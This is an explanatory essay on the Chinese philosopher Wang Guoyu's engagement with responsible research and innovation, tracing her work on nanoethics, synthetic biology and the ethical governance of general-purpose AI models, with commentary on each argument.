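# Wang Guoyu on responsible research and innovation in China

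## Responsible innovation and its arrival in China

Responsible research and innovation (RRI), often shortened to responsible innovation (负责任创新), is an approach to science policy that took shape in Europe and the United States in the 2000s and early 2010s. Its supporters want researchers, funders, companies and the public to discuss the purpose of research and its possible effects on people while the work can still change course. Chinese scholars took up the idea around 2010. Wang Guoyu, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University in Shanghai, has worked with the idea and argues that ethical reflection should be part of research and development from the start.

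Wang came to the subject through German philosophy. According to Fudan University's profile *Guoyu Wang* (2026), she took a master's degree in philosophy and German literature at the Freie Universität Berlin in 1997 and a doctorate at Dalian University of Technology in 2007, under a joint programme with the University of Stuttgart. Fudan's faculty page *Wang Guoyu* lists a state-funded project on German technology ethics from 2009 to 2012, and her book on the same subject came out in 2018. She taught at Dalian from 2002 and became a professor at Fudan in 2016. Since November 2022 she has directed the Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future, which Fudan runs with the China Association for Science and Technology. She writes about ethics committees partly from experience, as a member of the medical ethics subcommittee of the National Ethics Committee and of Shanghai's expert committee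 on AI ethics.

### The definition and the four dimensions

Most authors quote the definition of RRI by René von Schomberg, an official in the European Commission's research directorate who was writing in a personal capacity. In *Prospects for technology assessment in a framework of responsible research and innovation* (2012), he describes RRI as "a transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and "societal actors" become "mutually responsive to each other". They consider whether the process and the products it brings to market are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society.

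Von Schomberg gives the broad terms "acceptable", "sustainable" and "desirable" specific meanings by tying each to European Union documents. An acceptable product complies with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and meets the EU's level of safety protection. A sustainable one contributes to the EU's objective of sustainable development. A desirable one serves aims in the Treaty on European Union, such as quality of life and equality between women and men. Carl Mitcham and Robert Frodeman, two American philosophers, had urged scientists to join citizens in a search for the common good. Von Schomberg objects that modern societies hold competing ideas of the good life and that the proposal gives no way to reach a consensus. He relies on the treaty's aims because, he argues, Europeans have already agreed on them democratically.

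This makes the definition hard to apply outside the EU. The three words can still be used there, but the documents behind them have no force, so a Chinese user has to find another basis for "acceptable" and "desirable" or leave their meaning open.

In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) made the idea usable by research teams. They developed their framework partly alongside an early British project on geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate. They describe responsible innovation as "taking care of the future" and give it four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

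Von Schomberg imagines a device that detects disease before any symptom appears. Suppose a university team wants to build it.

Anticipation means asking systematically, early on, what the research could lead to. The team would ask what happens to a healthy person who learns of a coming illness that nobody can treat, whether insurers or employers might start to demand the test, and whether hospitals might move money out of prevention to pay for it. The team does not have to predict which of these will happen, only to consider several plausible futures while the design is still easy to change.

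Reflexivity means that the team examines its own aims, assumptions and limits. Von Schomberg identifies the assumption that probably lies behind such a detector, which is that medicine must find every disease, even if no treatment exists or the person would not consider themselves ill. The engineers may never have noticed that they believe this. They would also have to admit what they do not know, such as how often an early sign does not lead to disease.

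Inclusion gives the public and other affected groups a part in the decisions. Patients, family doctors and healthy people who might one day take the test would all have a say while the sensor is still in early design. Some of them may want a detector for a different disease, or no detector at all.

Responsiveness, the last step, requires the team to change its plans based on the other three, which otherwise produce little more than reports. The team might limit the device to conditions that doctors can treat, let users choose which results they see, or drop the project.

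A safety check on the finished detector would come later and cover only whether the sensor injures anyone and whether its readings are accurate. By then the team would have chosen the diseases and spent the money, and the device could pass every test and still be something few people wanted. Von Schomberg argues for starting early largely because of this lag. Decades can pass before an invention reaches the market, and governing bodies failed to anticipate either the use of the internet or the partial failure of genetically modified organisms in Europe.

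Technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects to inform decisions about it, has traditionally focused on risks and adverse effects. Von Schomberg wants policy to look for the "right" impacts as well, which includes asking whether researchers have posed the right problem. In his view, the world food problem is mainly one of distribution, and it is irresponsible to rely chiefly on faster technical innovation to solve it. RRI keeps risk assessment as one part of a larger inquiry.

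### How Chinese scholars took it up

*Humanizing RRI in a Cosmopolitan World* (2024), a call for papers from the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences (IHNS) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives a short history of how responsible innovation was received in China. It dates the arrival to 2010, when two scholars returned to China, one from the Netherlands and one from the United States, and wrote about responsible innovation in nanomedicine and in engineering ethics. Surveys of the foreign literature followed, then theoretical papers, policy studies, work on the risks of particular technologies, and case studies. The case studies covered subjects as varied as quality control in the space industry, a water clean-up in Hangzhou, and a self-driving car laboratory at Tsinghua University. Two early ones dealt with the port and the high-tech park of Dalian, where Wang was then teaching.

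The term reached official documents in 2016, in the government's five-year plan for scientific and technological innovation. Three years later, Science Press in Beijing published a Chinese-language volume on the theory and practice of responsible innovation, edited by Wang Qian and the Dutch philosopher Philip Brey. It includes a case study from Changsha County, *Framings of Responsible Innovation in a Chinese Grassroots Context* (Li, 2019).

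Yang and Tang (2023), in *负责任研究与创新的国际研究* (International research on RRI), analysed 657 papers and found that Dutch and British scholars led the field, while China still produced few publications. Within China, the approach has continued to spread to new subjects. He (2024), in *生成式人工智能技术的伦理风险及负责任创新治理研究* (Ethical risks and responsible-innovation governance of generative AI), proposes building the four dimensions into successive upgrades of generative AI systems.

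Liu Zhanxiong, interviewed in *Responsible Innovation in China* for the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), mentions three complaints by Chinese colleagues about responsible innovation: careless use of the model may confuse values, the theorists draw too many distinctions and give too little guidance, and nobody has asked which research is the most irresponsible. Liu himself thinks the main difficulty is joining the theory to Chinese practice.

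### Whether it fits a developing country

Lu Gao, Miao Liao and Yandong Zhao addressed that difficulty in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, using policy documents and interviews. Although the EU funded their research as part of a project on putting RRI into practice, they look for places where Chinese concerns already come close to the European model rather than treating it as a standard that China fails to meet.

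They find three such places in government. The first is ethical regulation, where China has plenty of rules but implements them weakly. They argue that officials often care more about calming criticism quickly than about shaping how scientists behave. The second is the popularisation of science, which the leadership ranks alongside innovation. Most of it still consists of experts explaining science to the public, though some newer efforts let the public respond. The third is environmental policy, under the official heading of "ecological civilisation".

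Companies' views of responsible innovation differed by industry. At a workshop in February 2017, representatives of traditional firms did not know the term and saw it as a product of highly developed societies, but they wanted China to adopt it. Some participants thought Chinese companies had a key duty to lower the price of products whose technology a monopoly controls, a very different concern from the usual European ones about privacy or public trust. The internet company Tencent, by contrast, was already saying that rules for AI should come before the industry develops.

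Scientists who did public outreach had a stronger sense of social responsibility than their colleagues, and those with experience of Western laboratories were more attentive to public engagement. The interviews cannot show whether outreach strengthens the sense of responsibility or results from it, since scientists who already care about the public may be more likely to volunteer.

Gao and colleagues found that the people they interviewed put catching up with international competitors before responsibility to the wider society. They also found no institution in which government, companies and scientists could talk to one another across levels. They write that each group might do its own duty without anyone taking up the shared responsibility that RRI is about. They regard the mention in the five-year plan as closer to a slogan than a programme. *RRI in China and South Africa*, a report on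 cultural adaptation, likewise describes the term as uncommon in China but identifies related practices, mainly in science communication and the social responsibility of researchers.

### The call to "humanize" RRI

Gao later organised the 2024 call for papers, which invited a Chinese perspective in the same journal. In it, IHNS criticises RRI in both Europe and China for working from the top down and focusing on "stakeholders" such as governments and corporations while overlooking individual researchers. Its example is He Jiankui, the scientist behind the gene-edited babies announced in 2018. After three years in prison, he returned to research and refused to answer questions about ethics. China had meanwhile tightened its rules, leading to new ethics regulations in 2022 and 2023. IHNS asks how someone like him understands those rules from his own point of view, which a study of institutions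 alone is unlikely to reveal.

Not all the replies followed the call's direction. Zhang, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *How to re-found RRI in a cosmopolitan world*, studied two crises at BGI, a genetics company in Shenzhen. (The Gao here is Jie Gao, a different author.) They conclude that rising nationalism has undermined the idea of science as a common human enterprise. They also take "humanizing" to mean reflective, collective responsibility rather than responsibility centred on the individual, because modern science is the work of large organisations. This is nearly the opposite of what the call proposed. Li and Zhao (2025), in *Humanizing RRI in mega engineering projects*, stay closer to the call. They study the Hong Kong–Zhuhai–Macao Bridge, examining how the small-scale actions of the people involved and the surrounding structures shape each other.

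One answer came from Europe, where RRI scholars and practitioners tried to rethink their own work with the help of Daoist philosophy, as Blanchard and Strand (2024) report in *East in the West*. The exercise is modest, but it means that ideas no longer move in only one direction.

### Where Wang's position is to be found

Wang's fullest treatment of RRI is a co-authored article on synthetic biology, the engineering of new or altered living systems. Ma and Wang (2020), in *合成生物学的“负责任创新”* ("Responsible Innovation" in Synthetic Biology), quote von Schomberg's definition and set out the four dimensions. Ma Shiwen, the first author, was a doctoral student at Dalian, and Wang was the corresponding author, so the views belong to both.

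Ma and Wang add to the European texts, among other things, an account of where responsible innovation came from. They trace it to Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher whose 1979 book argued that people alive now owe a duty to future generations, even for consequences they cannot foresee. Ma and Wang think that Jonas alerted people to the danger but left responsibility rather abstract and metaphysical, and that RRI turns it into something people can act on. Wang's German training shows most here. They also trace RRI to technology assessment and to the research on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project from 1990. They repeat a standard criticism of that research, that scientists did the science while ethicists and lawyers handled the ethics and had no means of influencing what the scientists were trying to do.

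Ma and Wang then make six proposals for China:

- faster biosafety legislation, with a "negative list" of research that nobody may do
- risk assessment and ethics review from the moment researchers apply for a project
- ethics training for researchers, together with closer supervision
- channels for dialogue with the public
- cooperation between disciplines
- international cooperation on governance

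In the article, Ma and Wang name two basic values, innovation in biotechnology and the security of society, and want them weighed equally. They do not mention von Schomberg's treaty. Their choice of values partly reflects when they were writing. They revised the text in March 2020, a month after Xi Jinping called for biosafety to become part of the national security system.

The six proposals cover the four dimensions unevenly. They provide substantial mechanisms for anticipation. For inclusion, they offer popular science, surveys of what the public would accept, and a promise to collect differing opinions, though Ma and Wang concede that public participation is a weak spot of RRI because lay people often lack the background to judge the science. Responsiveness, which they translate as "feedback/response" (反馈/响应), is the weakest, since none of the proposals would require a project to change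 direction in response to public views.

The rest of Wang's position is spread across texts on particular subjects, many of them co-authored. The most relevant here are a 2011 paper on nanotechnology; a 2021 article with the computer scientist Mei Hong on the ethical order of the digital world; a 2022 paper with several co-authors on general models, the large AI systems that developers can adapt to many tasks; "Three levels of ethical governance of science and technology" (2023); and "Ethics committees promote responsible research in China" (2024). Only some of these refer to RRI by name. Wang and Mei do so in their abstract, where they list responsible innovation through law and policy as one of three existing approaches to the ethics of digitalisation. They also cite von Schomberg's 2012 chapter and the 2013 article by Stilgoe and colleagues.

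## Nanotechnology: judging a technology before its effects are known

Nanotechnology is work with matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres, a nanometre being a millionth of a millimetre. Familiar substances often behave differently at that size, which makes them useful but also makes their effects on health and the environment hard to foresee. *纳米伦理* (Nanoethics), by Wang, Gong and Zhang (2011), reviews the ethical debate about the field. Wang was still at Dalian when she and her two colleagues wrote it for a Chinese science journal's special section on the safety and ethics of nanotechnology. Liu and Chen (2011), of the national nanoscience centre in Beijing, covered the safety of nanomaterials in the same section, and both teams drew on the same state grant.

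Wang and colleagues trace nanoethics to two worries, that nanotechnology might be dangerous and that fear of it would hold it back. In 1986 the American futurist Eric Drexler warned that self-copying machines could threaten life on earth, and by 2003 the environmental group ETC wanted research halted worldwide. Meanwhile, the American nanotechnology programme had set aside $16–28 million for research on social effects in 2001 and spent less than half of it. The critics who publicised this wanted to protect nanotechnology, and argued that only closing the gap between the science and its ethics could prevent a halt.

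The review came out two years before Stilgoe and colleagues published the four dimensions of RRI and does not use their terms, but much of it fits under two of them, anticipation and inclusion. The review and the framework also share a background. Macnaghten, who co-wrote the 2013 framework, had earlier argued with Kearnes and Wynne in *Nanotechnology, governance and public deliberation* that because nanotechnology was at such an early, undetermined stage, social scientists had an extraordinary chance to help shape it.

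### Three uncertainties and a dilemma

Wang, Gong and Zhang find it uncertain what nanotechnology is, what people would use it for and how it would affect society. UNESCO had counted dozens of definitions. The name refers only to a size, so it covers work by chemists, biologists and electronic engineers who share no method. Nanotechnology is an "enabling technology", which makes other things possible or better without being an end product, and its uses could range from spacecraft to household goods. Some nano-products were already on sale, but most discussion of their social consequences rested on imagined futures.

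The paper distinguishes this from ordinary technical uncertainty, which concerns how a system varies under outside disturbances. An engineer can test how a bridge behaves in high wind, but cannot test a use that does not exist yet.

If ethicists wait until nanotechnology is mature, it may already have done irreversible harm. But if they judge it now, they are judging a vision, which carries a "moral risk" of its own. The authors take that phrase from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann and do not explain it further. Presumably they mean that condemning the technology could deprive patients of a treatment because of a danger that never existed, and that approving it could lend moral authority to something harmful.

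The first half of the dilemma was already familiar. The legal scholar Lin (2011) quotes David Collingridge's 1980 observation that once a technology's unwanted consequences become apparent, "it is no longer easily controlled". For Collingridge, acting early was difficult because too little was known. Wang and her co-authors add that judging a technology early can itself be morally wrong.

They reply that doing nothing is a way to evade responsibility, and that uncertainty makes ethical reflection more necessary. Lives and property are at stake, and an ethical framework matters more when knowledge and experience cannot show people the limits of what they may do.

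This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait, but a weaker one to the worry about moral risk. Needing to judge urgently does not make guesses more reliable, and the paper concedes that even carefully built scenarios start from present-day knowledge and norms.

The reply is not enough by itself. The German philosopher Armin Grunwald, whom Wang and colleagues cite, offers some support for it. He holds that people can assess some aims and methods without predicting any consequences. Wang and colleagues seem to make this kind of assessment when they discuss factories. Workers who handle nanoparticles have a right to know what scientists have learned about toxicity and to choose whether to take the risk, whatever nanotechnology later becomes.

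In *Real-time technology assessment*, the American science-policy scholars Guston and Sarewitz (2002) argue that good decisions do not require accurate forecasts. Nobody can predict an individual hurricane far in advance, yet building codes and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. Guston and Sarewitz recommend small, informed steps, with close monitoring and correction along the way. On this view, ethicists need to judge only the next step in nanotechnology, not the technology as a whole. This approach works less well if a step cannot be undone, as might be true of releasing long-lived particles into the environment.

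### Three ways to assess an unfinished technology

Wang, Gong and Zhang describe three assessment methods, which correspond to the three stages of a German research project. Steinfeldt, von Gleich and colleagues (2004) report the project's full results in *Nachhaltigkeitseffekte durch Herstellung und Anwendung nanotechnologischer Produkte* (Sustainability effects of making and using nanotechnological products).

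**Prospective assessment** starts from the properties of a material and works out what they might cause. *Nanotechnology and Sustainability* (Steinfeldt, Petschow and colleagues, 2004), a shorter English account, describes this as asking what about the technology might cause effects instead of what the effects are. For example, nanoparticles are small and mobile, so they may reach the deepest parts of the lungs or pass from the blood into the brain. They also have a large surface area for their weight, which usually makes them more reactive. Researchers can start testing for these dangers before they know the final product. Wang and colleagues credit the method with an important role in precautions against nanoparticles.

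**Process-tracking assessment** compares a particular application with the product or process it would replace. One of their examples compares a catalyst made of carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow cylinders of carbon, with the usual iron-oxide catalyst for making styrene, the raw material of polystyrene. They give no figures, but the German project does. The conventional process uses 6.36 megajoules of energy per kilogram at this step. With nanotubes, the reaction releases heat instead of absorbing it, which saves 1.20 megajoules. Running the reaction at 400°C instead of 600°C saves another 1.59, and changing the reaction medium saves 0.32. The total falls to 3.25 megajoules, about half.

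The saving shrinks to 8–9 per cent over the whole chain from raw materials to finished styrene. The nanotube catalyst also removes a source of heavy-metal emissions. However, Steinfeldt and colleagues had no detailed data on the new process and estimated its energy use from a general description of the technology. They used life-cycle assessment, which had no generally accepted way of counting toxicity to people or ecosystems, so they did not assess the possible risks of nanotubes, which were nanoethicists' main worry, and left them for further study.

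(Wang and her co-authors credit this research to an institute in Karlsruhe, probably because its website carried the article by Steinfeldt (2004) to which they link. The project belonged to the Institute for Ecological Economy Research in Berlin, working with the University of Bremen.)

**Constructive assessment** assumes that many people shape a technology between basic research and disposal. Assessors examine each stage separately, identify who is responsible for it and devise suitable precautions. Wang, Gong and Zhang follow Steinfeldt in holding that the scope for prevention is greatest during research and shrinks as the technology takes form. Steinfeldt and colleagues attribute this to the money already invested and the inertia of existing systems. Once a product is in use, people can do little more than add safeguards, usually at high cost.

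The authors think all three methods move technology assessment away from judging only what has already happened. They want ethicists to help shape a technology as well as judge its results, and they conclude that moral assessment of nanotechnology is then both possible and obligatory. The catalyst study suggests that no single method is enough. A process-tracking comparison needs a fairly definite application, and a prospective study can identify a hazard without showing whether the benefits justify it.

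### Real-time technology assessment

The review gives most space to a model from Guston and Sarewitz, who wanted social scientists to work alongside natural scientists from the outset. The model has four connected parts that run at the same time.

*Analogical case studies* look at how people responded to earlier innovations. Researchers studying a laboratory's plan to build artificial cells, for example, could compare the cells with organ transplants and other medical implants, or with genetically modified organisms, which the public received differently in medicine than in farming. Each past case suggests what to look out for, though none is conclusive. The technique is still in use. A 2024 conference panel, *Not Doomed to Repeat It*, was devoted to it.

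*Research program mapping* means using publication data and interviews to find out who is working on what. One such survey in 1995 found many kinds of nanotechnology researchers but little exchange between them. Wang and colleagues describe the activity correctly but translate its name as "drafting a research plan" (制定研究方案), which could lead Chinese readers to expect decisions about future work rather than a map of existing work.

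*Communication and early warning* tracks media coverage and public attitudes. Guston and Sarewitz imagine engineered crystals that float in the air and capture pollution. People who want cleaner air might still be afraid of breathing in the crystals, and it would help the designers to learn this before they have a product.

*Technology assessment and choice* brings scientists and the public together. Assessors write an initial scenario of what the research could lead to. Scientists and lay people then discuss it and produce alternatives, and the scientists may choose different research questions as a result. Interviews and diaries record what changes. Guston and Sarewitz hypothesize that these discussions will lead scientists to change their priorities to increase good effects and reduce bad ones, and they treat this as a claim to be tested.

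The Chinese version, which relies on a secondary source, places public hearings and consensus conferences (panels in which citizens question experts and write a joint report) under communication. The last part becomes an analysis from scientific, ethical, social, legal and political perspectives, intended to bring nanotechnology closer to public expectations. The public still has a say, but citizens' objections no longer feed directly into scientists' next experiments. Wang and colleagues also describe the model as mainly about whether the public will accept the consequences, which is narrower than the original, where the discussion is supposed to change the research.

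Guston and Sarewitz acknowledge several obstacles. Nanotechnology was already too large for a single assessment, so they proposed pilot projects. Public concern usually arises only after a product reaches the market, and people may see little reason to discuss crystals that do not exist. The organisers might have to advertise for participants or pay them.

### The case for public participation

Wang, Gong and Zhang think that nanotechnology is morally defensible only if the public takes part in decisions about it. The state pays for most of the basic research, in China as elsewhere, so taxpayers are entitled to know where it is going and to help make policy. A few people also collect the profits, while most bear the risks to health and the environment. Finally, they believe European and American experience has proved that a technology needs public support.

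These reasons do not all justify the same thing. The argument from unequal risk seems the strongest, because people do not usually accept that others may endanger them for profit without asking. Yet the authors draw from it only a right to full information about the consequences. The argument from public support again reflects the old wish to protect nanotechnology from its critics. It is the weakest basis for real participation, because a government could win support through good publicity without listening to people who want a project stopped.

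Wang and colleagues cite the dispute over genetically modified rice to show that the matter was pressing in China. They write that most Chinese people were optimistic about science, but that the argument and resistance over large-scale planting showed a growing demand to be informed and to have a choice. They base this on media coverage from around the beginning of 2010, not a survey, so the trend is plausible but unmeasured.

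They also draw on Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, who holds that scientific knowledge and social order produce each other. If so, scientists and engineers always help produce social order as well as knowledge, so other people have a stake in their work. The authors add that a public that helps produce nanotechnology should share responsibility for its effects.

An obvious objection is that the public knows very little about nanotechnology. Wang, Gong and Zhang accept that this is a serious difficulty, in Europe and America as much as in China. They answer that this ignorance obliges scientists to explain the advantages and dangers openly and in full. They cite the ethicist Robert McGinn, who says that scientists and engineers should do no foreseeable harm, try to protect the people their work may affect, and warn those at risk even if they cannot remove the danger. McGinn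 also expects them to serve the legitimate interests of an employer or client. Wang, Gong and Zhang do not discuss what should happen when an employer prefers to keep the warning private.

They also give scholars in the humanities and social sciences a role. These scholars can serve as trained representatives of the public interest and carry views between experts, officials and citizens. They can also ask what a good life is and whether the technology contributes to one. Asking these questions is easier to defend than representing the public, since nobody chose these scholars as representatives, and officials may find it convenient to consult a philosopher instead of the public. Guston and Sarewitz answer the objection more directly by pointing out that ordinary citizens have dealt competently with technical questions at consensus conferences in many countries. Wang still had doubts about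 this in her 2020 article with Ma.

### Global governance, and what China lacked

Wang, Gong and Zhang consider these problems too large for one country to solve alone. Governments expect nanotechnology to bring economic and military strength, so each has a reason to push ahead with it. A few rich countries and multinational companies hold most of the patents, which raises costs for developing countries and could create a "nano-divide". They cite the philosopher Joachim Schummer as saying that no country had a legal framework specific to nanotechnology, and that differences between national laws would obstruct joint research and distribute the risks unfairly.

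By governance they mean continuing coordination among states, companies and other groups, rather than control by a single authority. They support a plan from UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology. Experts would first identify the ethical issues, then examine what international action would be relevant, and finally prepare a framework agreement across cultures and a permanent international committee. They warn that without an agreement, destructive competition would eventually hold back the technology. They do not explain why a country that expects to win that competition would sign.

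They wrote in 2011 that research on nanoethics in China had only just begun and that the country had almost no voice in the international debate. The Chinese public had barely started to think about the ethical issues and did not know enough about the technology. They describe these gaps in knowledge and awareness but do not name a Chinese institution or procedure that was missing, although the kind of participation they wanted would need one.

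Wang's later work returns to the problem of uncertainty more clearly than to these methods. The six proposals she and Ma made for synthetic biology keep the early start, public dialogue and cooperation between disciplines, but don't include the three-part scheme or real-time technology assessment. Two years later, Teng, Wang and Wang (2022), in *通用模型的伦理与治理* (Ethics and governance of general models), put uncertainty first in their list of the ethical challenges of large AI models.

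## General-purpose AI models: ethics during development

A year before the paper on general models, Wang and Mei wrote about digital technology as a whole. They argued that ethical problems arise in the digital world because the people and things in it are virtual and removed from their usual settings. They also described three approaches others had already taken to these problems.

One path is criticism of "dataism". Wang and Mei cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who uses the word for the belief that everything consists of data flows and that a thing's value is its contribution to processing them. Critics object that people are more than their data. Wang and Mei also cite a 2020 commentary by the philosopher Duan Weiwen on the "civility code", a phone-based score for good conduct that the city of Suzhou had just introduced. Duan called it pseudo-science presented as big data.

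Engineers can also build ethics into algorithms and artefacts. Philosophers call it "moral materialisation" when artefacts are used this way. A speed bump, for instance, slows drivers who would ignore a sign. A digital equivalent might be a file that deletes itself after a set date, which protects people's privacy without anyone having to remember to delete it.

The remaining option is to pursue responsible innovation through law and policy. This is narrower than the European idea, because Stilgoe and colleagues wanted researchers to question their own aims, and a law can do little to make them do that.

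All three paths leave most of the work to philosophers, engineers and officials. Wang and Mei want the public to be able to take part in the digital transformation and in governing it, so they call on China to put as much effort into people's digital abilities as into digital infrastructure. The 2020 article with Ma treated the public's lack of knowledge as a weak spot of RRI, whereas Wang and Mei treat it as something the state can remedy. Digital literacy was low, averaging 43.6 out of 100 in a 2021 survey cited by Wang Shuo, Wen and Li (2024) in *中国式现代化视域下科技伦理治理的问题意识* (Problem awareness in the governance of science and technology ethics). But people who understand how an algorithm works also need somewhere to object to it, which better skills do not provide.

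### Emergence and homogeneity

Teng, Wang and Wang discuss general models (通用模型), which developers train once on a huge body of data and then adapt to different tasks. Before such models, developers mostly built a separate system for each task, an approach the three compare to workshop production. Wang Guoyu was the corresponding author. Her two co-authors worked at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped fund the research and builds general models itself. The three finished revising the text in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT.

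They trace most of the risks to two properties. One is **emergence**, meaning that a model's abilities arise during large-scale training without anyone building them in. OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so. New abilities can bring dangers that developers did not foresee.

**Homogeneity** means that many systems are alike. Developers use similar designs for text, images and protein structures, and they build many products on the same model. For example, more than 320 applications used GPT-3 by February 2022. An improvement or flaw in a shared model affects every product built on it.

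This reasoning resembles the prospective assessment of nanoparticles. The authors call general models an "enabling technology", as Wang had called nanotechnology in 2011. But a toxicologist who knows that a particle is small can test whether it reaches the lungs. Some of a model's abilities emerge in training, and developers discover them only afterwards, so an assessment at the planning stage will always miss part of the risk.

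### Algorithms, data and computing power

The authors' main worry about algorithms is that they are unreliable in ways that are hard to predict. In 2015 Google researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and an image model identified it as a gibbon with high confidence. OpenAI researchers later stuck a label reading "iPod" on a green apple, and their model classified it as an iPod with 99.7 per cent confidence. People recognise a panda by features such as the black rings around its eyes, whereas these models rely on statistical associations between images and labels, which can fail without warning.

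Rare events are also a problem. Driving through a green light is nearly always safe, but not when someone on the crossing road runs a red. Most developers combined many safety principles into a single score, which can hide cases like this. The authors think such failures matter little in chess but a great deal in medicine, criminal justice or self-driving cars.

Training data raise ethical problems because they contain people's prejudices and personal details. When OpenAI tested an image model on 10,000 photographs of faces, it was more likely to label men and people under 20 as criminals, and women as nannies. Text from the open web can also include names, addresses and medical information, and every product built on a model trained on that text could reveal them.

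The computing power a model uses raises a question of justice, even if the model works perfectly. The authors cite estimates that training various language models emits between 0.012 and 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and research showing that most companies use more energy running such models than training them. Rich countries get most of the benefit, while poorer countries and future generations suffer more of the climate effects.

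### The model as a mirror

The most philosophical part of the paper concerns how a general-purpose model affects people's knowledge of the world. A language model learns which words tend to occur together. If "bread and jam" is common in its training data, it will suggest "jam" after "bread and". If the data mostly connect a group of people with crime, it will reproduce that connection. Teng and colleagues therefore call the model a "mirror" of its training data, which may differ considerably from the world.

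They develop this using the American philosopher Don Ihde's distinction between several ways in which technology comes between people and the world. People look through a pair of glasses, which become almost part of the body, but they read a dashboard, which represents the state of the engine. A general model can work in both ways. When it works like a dashboard, it has to represent the world accurately, which biased data prevent. When it works like a pair of glasses, it has to be transparent, but nobody can fully follow how it gets from input to output. The authors add that people usually trust a speaker only if the speaker understands what they are saying, whereas a model offers correlations. They conclude that people must keep a larger role in the process.

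The mirror metaphor does not fit well with emergence. A mirror shows only what is in front of it, but a model with emergent abilities does things that nobody built into it. The metaphor also understates the developers' role. The authors themselves point out that somebody chose the data, decided what to remove and defined the categories. These choices matter most for responsible innovation because they are what researchers can change.

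### What a toxicity score measures

Developers in 2022 had two main technical remedies. They could clean the data before training or train the finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. Google's AI company DeepMind tried cleaning the data by removing text that Perspective API, a tool for rating online comments, marked as toxic.

The tool's scores come from human ratings. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, it scores 0.6, meaning a 60 per cent chance that people will consider it harmful. The score measures how many raters agree, not how severe the harm is. A crude insult scores 0.9 if nine out of ten raters object to it, while a coded call to attack a minority scores 0.4 if only four recognise it. A developer who removes everything above 0.5 would delete the insult but keep the call to attack in the model's training data. If all ten raters belonged to that minority,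 the second comment might score 1.0.

Teng and colleagues point out that whether a comment offends depends on the reader's experience and culture, and that the score cannot show how serious the offence is. They want developers to choose raters more carefully and to work out a graded scale guided by ethical theory. They do not say which theory, and people who disagree about whether a comment is toxic may also disagree about how toxic it is. Jia and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Risk analysis and response strategies for large language models), use AI and human experts together to analyse real cases and grade risks as high, medium or low. But they grade types of risk, so their grades do not help a developer decide which comments to delete.

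The second complaint is about the provider's power over how its model is used. OpenAI examined every proposed use of early versions of GPT-3 and stopped those that might do harm. Teng and colleagues accept that such measures reduced the risks, but object that if the provider alone holds the "ethical power" to review uses, the review becomes less effective and users face more risk. They do not explain why, but the reason may be that the company earns money from the uses it approves, and a customer whose application it rejects has nobody to appeal to. Homogeneity makes this worse, because one company's view of what is acceptable then applies to hundreds of products. On the other hand, the provider knows the model best and can cut off a dangerous use within minutes, which an outside committee probably could not.

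### Open, full-process, value-embedded

Teng, Wang and Wang end with three proposals. They do not link these proposals to the four dimensions of RRI, but the connections are fairly easy to see.

They call an approach **open** if it assesses a model's effects from many angles, including its effects on particular groups and in particular cultures. This requires ethics committees with members from several disciplines, transparent rules, a reasonable distribution of ethical power and third-party review. The proposal serves anticipation and inclusion, but it includes mainly experts. It does not give users or the people whom the model misrepresents a place on the committees. It also does not specify who would appoint a committee or whether the committee could stop a release. China's later rules on ethics review settle some of these points.

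A full-process approach brings ethics into every stage of developing a model and the products around it. Researchers and users would receive ethics training to support reflexivity, and engineers would develop better tools for correcting data and models along the way. These tools would make responsiveness possible, but the approach doesn't require it, since it includes no point at which a developer must stop and reconsider.

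They mention responsible innovation by name only for the **value-embedded** approach. They want researchers to explore whether responsible innovation and value-sensitive design, a method for building chosen human values into a technology during its design, can work for general models. The aim is to foresee where values might be missing, in conflict or violated, so the approach is mainly a form of anticipation. The hard part is choosing the values. Designers of hospital software can ask nurses and patients what matters to them, but developers of a general model don't know what other people will build with it, so they cannot easily tell whom to ask.

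### From filters to moral growth

The paper's technical examples are now out of date. As of 2026, the large developers train their models on people's judgements of the answers, and some also use written principles. They commonly test for dangerous abilities before a release, sometimes with outside testers, and publish at least some of the results. The complaint about ethical power still applies, because the company usually decides whether the results are good enough. It applies differently to models that anyone can download, because the developer has little control over their use.

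The worries have also grown. In July 2026 the institute Wang directs co-issued *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence), by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026).

Wang's own later papers develop two themes from 2022. Shi, Wang and Wang (2024), in *ESG视角下人工智能大模型风险识别与治理模型* (Identifying and governing the risks of large AI models from an ESG perspective), examine these models using the environmental, social and governance standards that investors apply to companies. They propose four strategies, depending on how long a risk lasts and how far it spreads: release, control, pilot and iteration. Piloting and iteration come closer to responsiveness than anything in the 2022 proposals, because a limited trial lets developers change course.

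ESG also relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of American company filings, draws on earlier research showing that companies often played down climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators forced them to be more open. If they treat AI risks the same way, voluntary reports will do little to spread the ethical power that worried Teng and colleagues.

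In *Possibilities and challenges in the moral growth of large language models* (2025), Wang and her co-authors discuss training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the training favours the ones they prefer. They see noticeable growth in the moral competence of language models, but ask whether this method can ever align them fully with human values. They find similarities with the ethics of the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought people develop morally by acting, seeing what follows and revising their habits.

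The comparison helps explain a development process that keeps correcting itself. However, Dewey's learner experiences the consequences of an action, while the model receives only a rater's judgment. Human feedback therefore has the same weakness as the toxicity scores, in that it depends on who the raters are. It also improves the model's answers without necessarily making the developers more reflective, and RRI is about the developers. Wang has continued to work on the subject, and AI-HSS (2025), a humanities institute in Chengdu, announced a talk by her that December on "Feasible Pathways for Moral Enhancement in AI". In the terms she and Mei used in 2021, that topic is closer to building ethics into algorithms than to responsible innovation.

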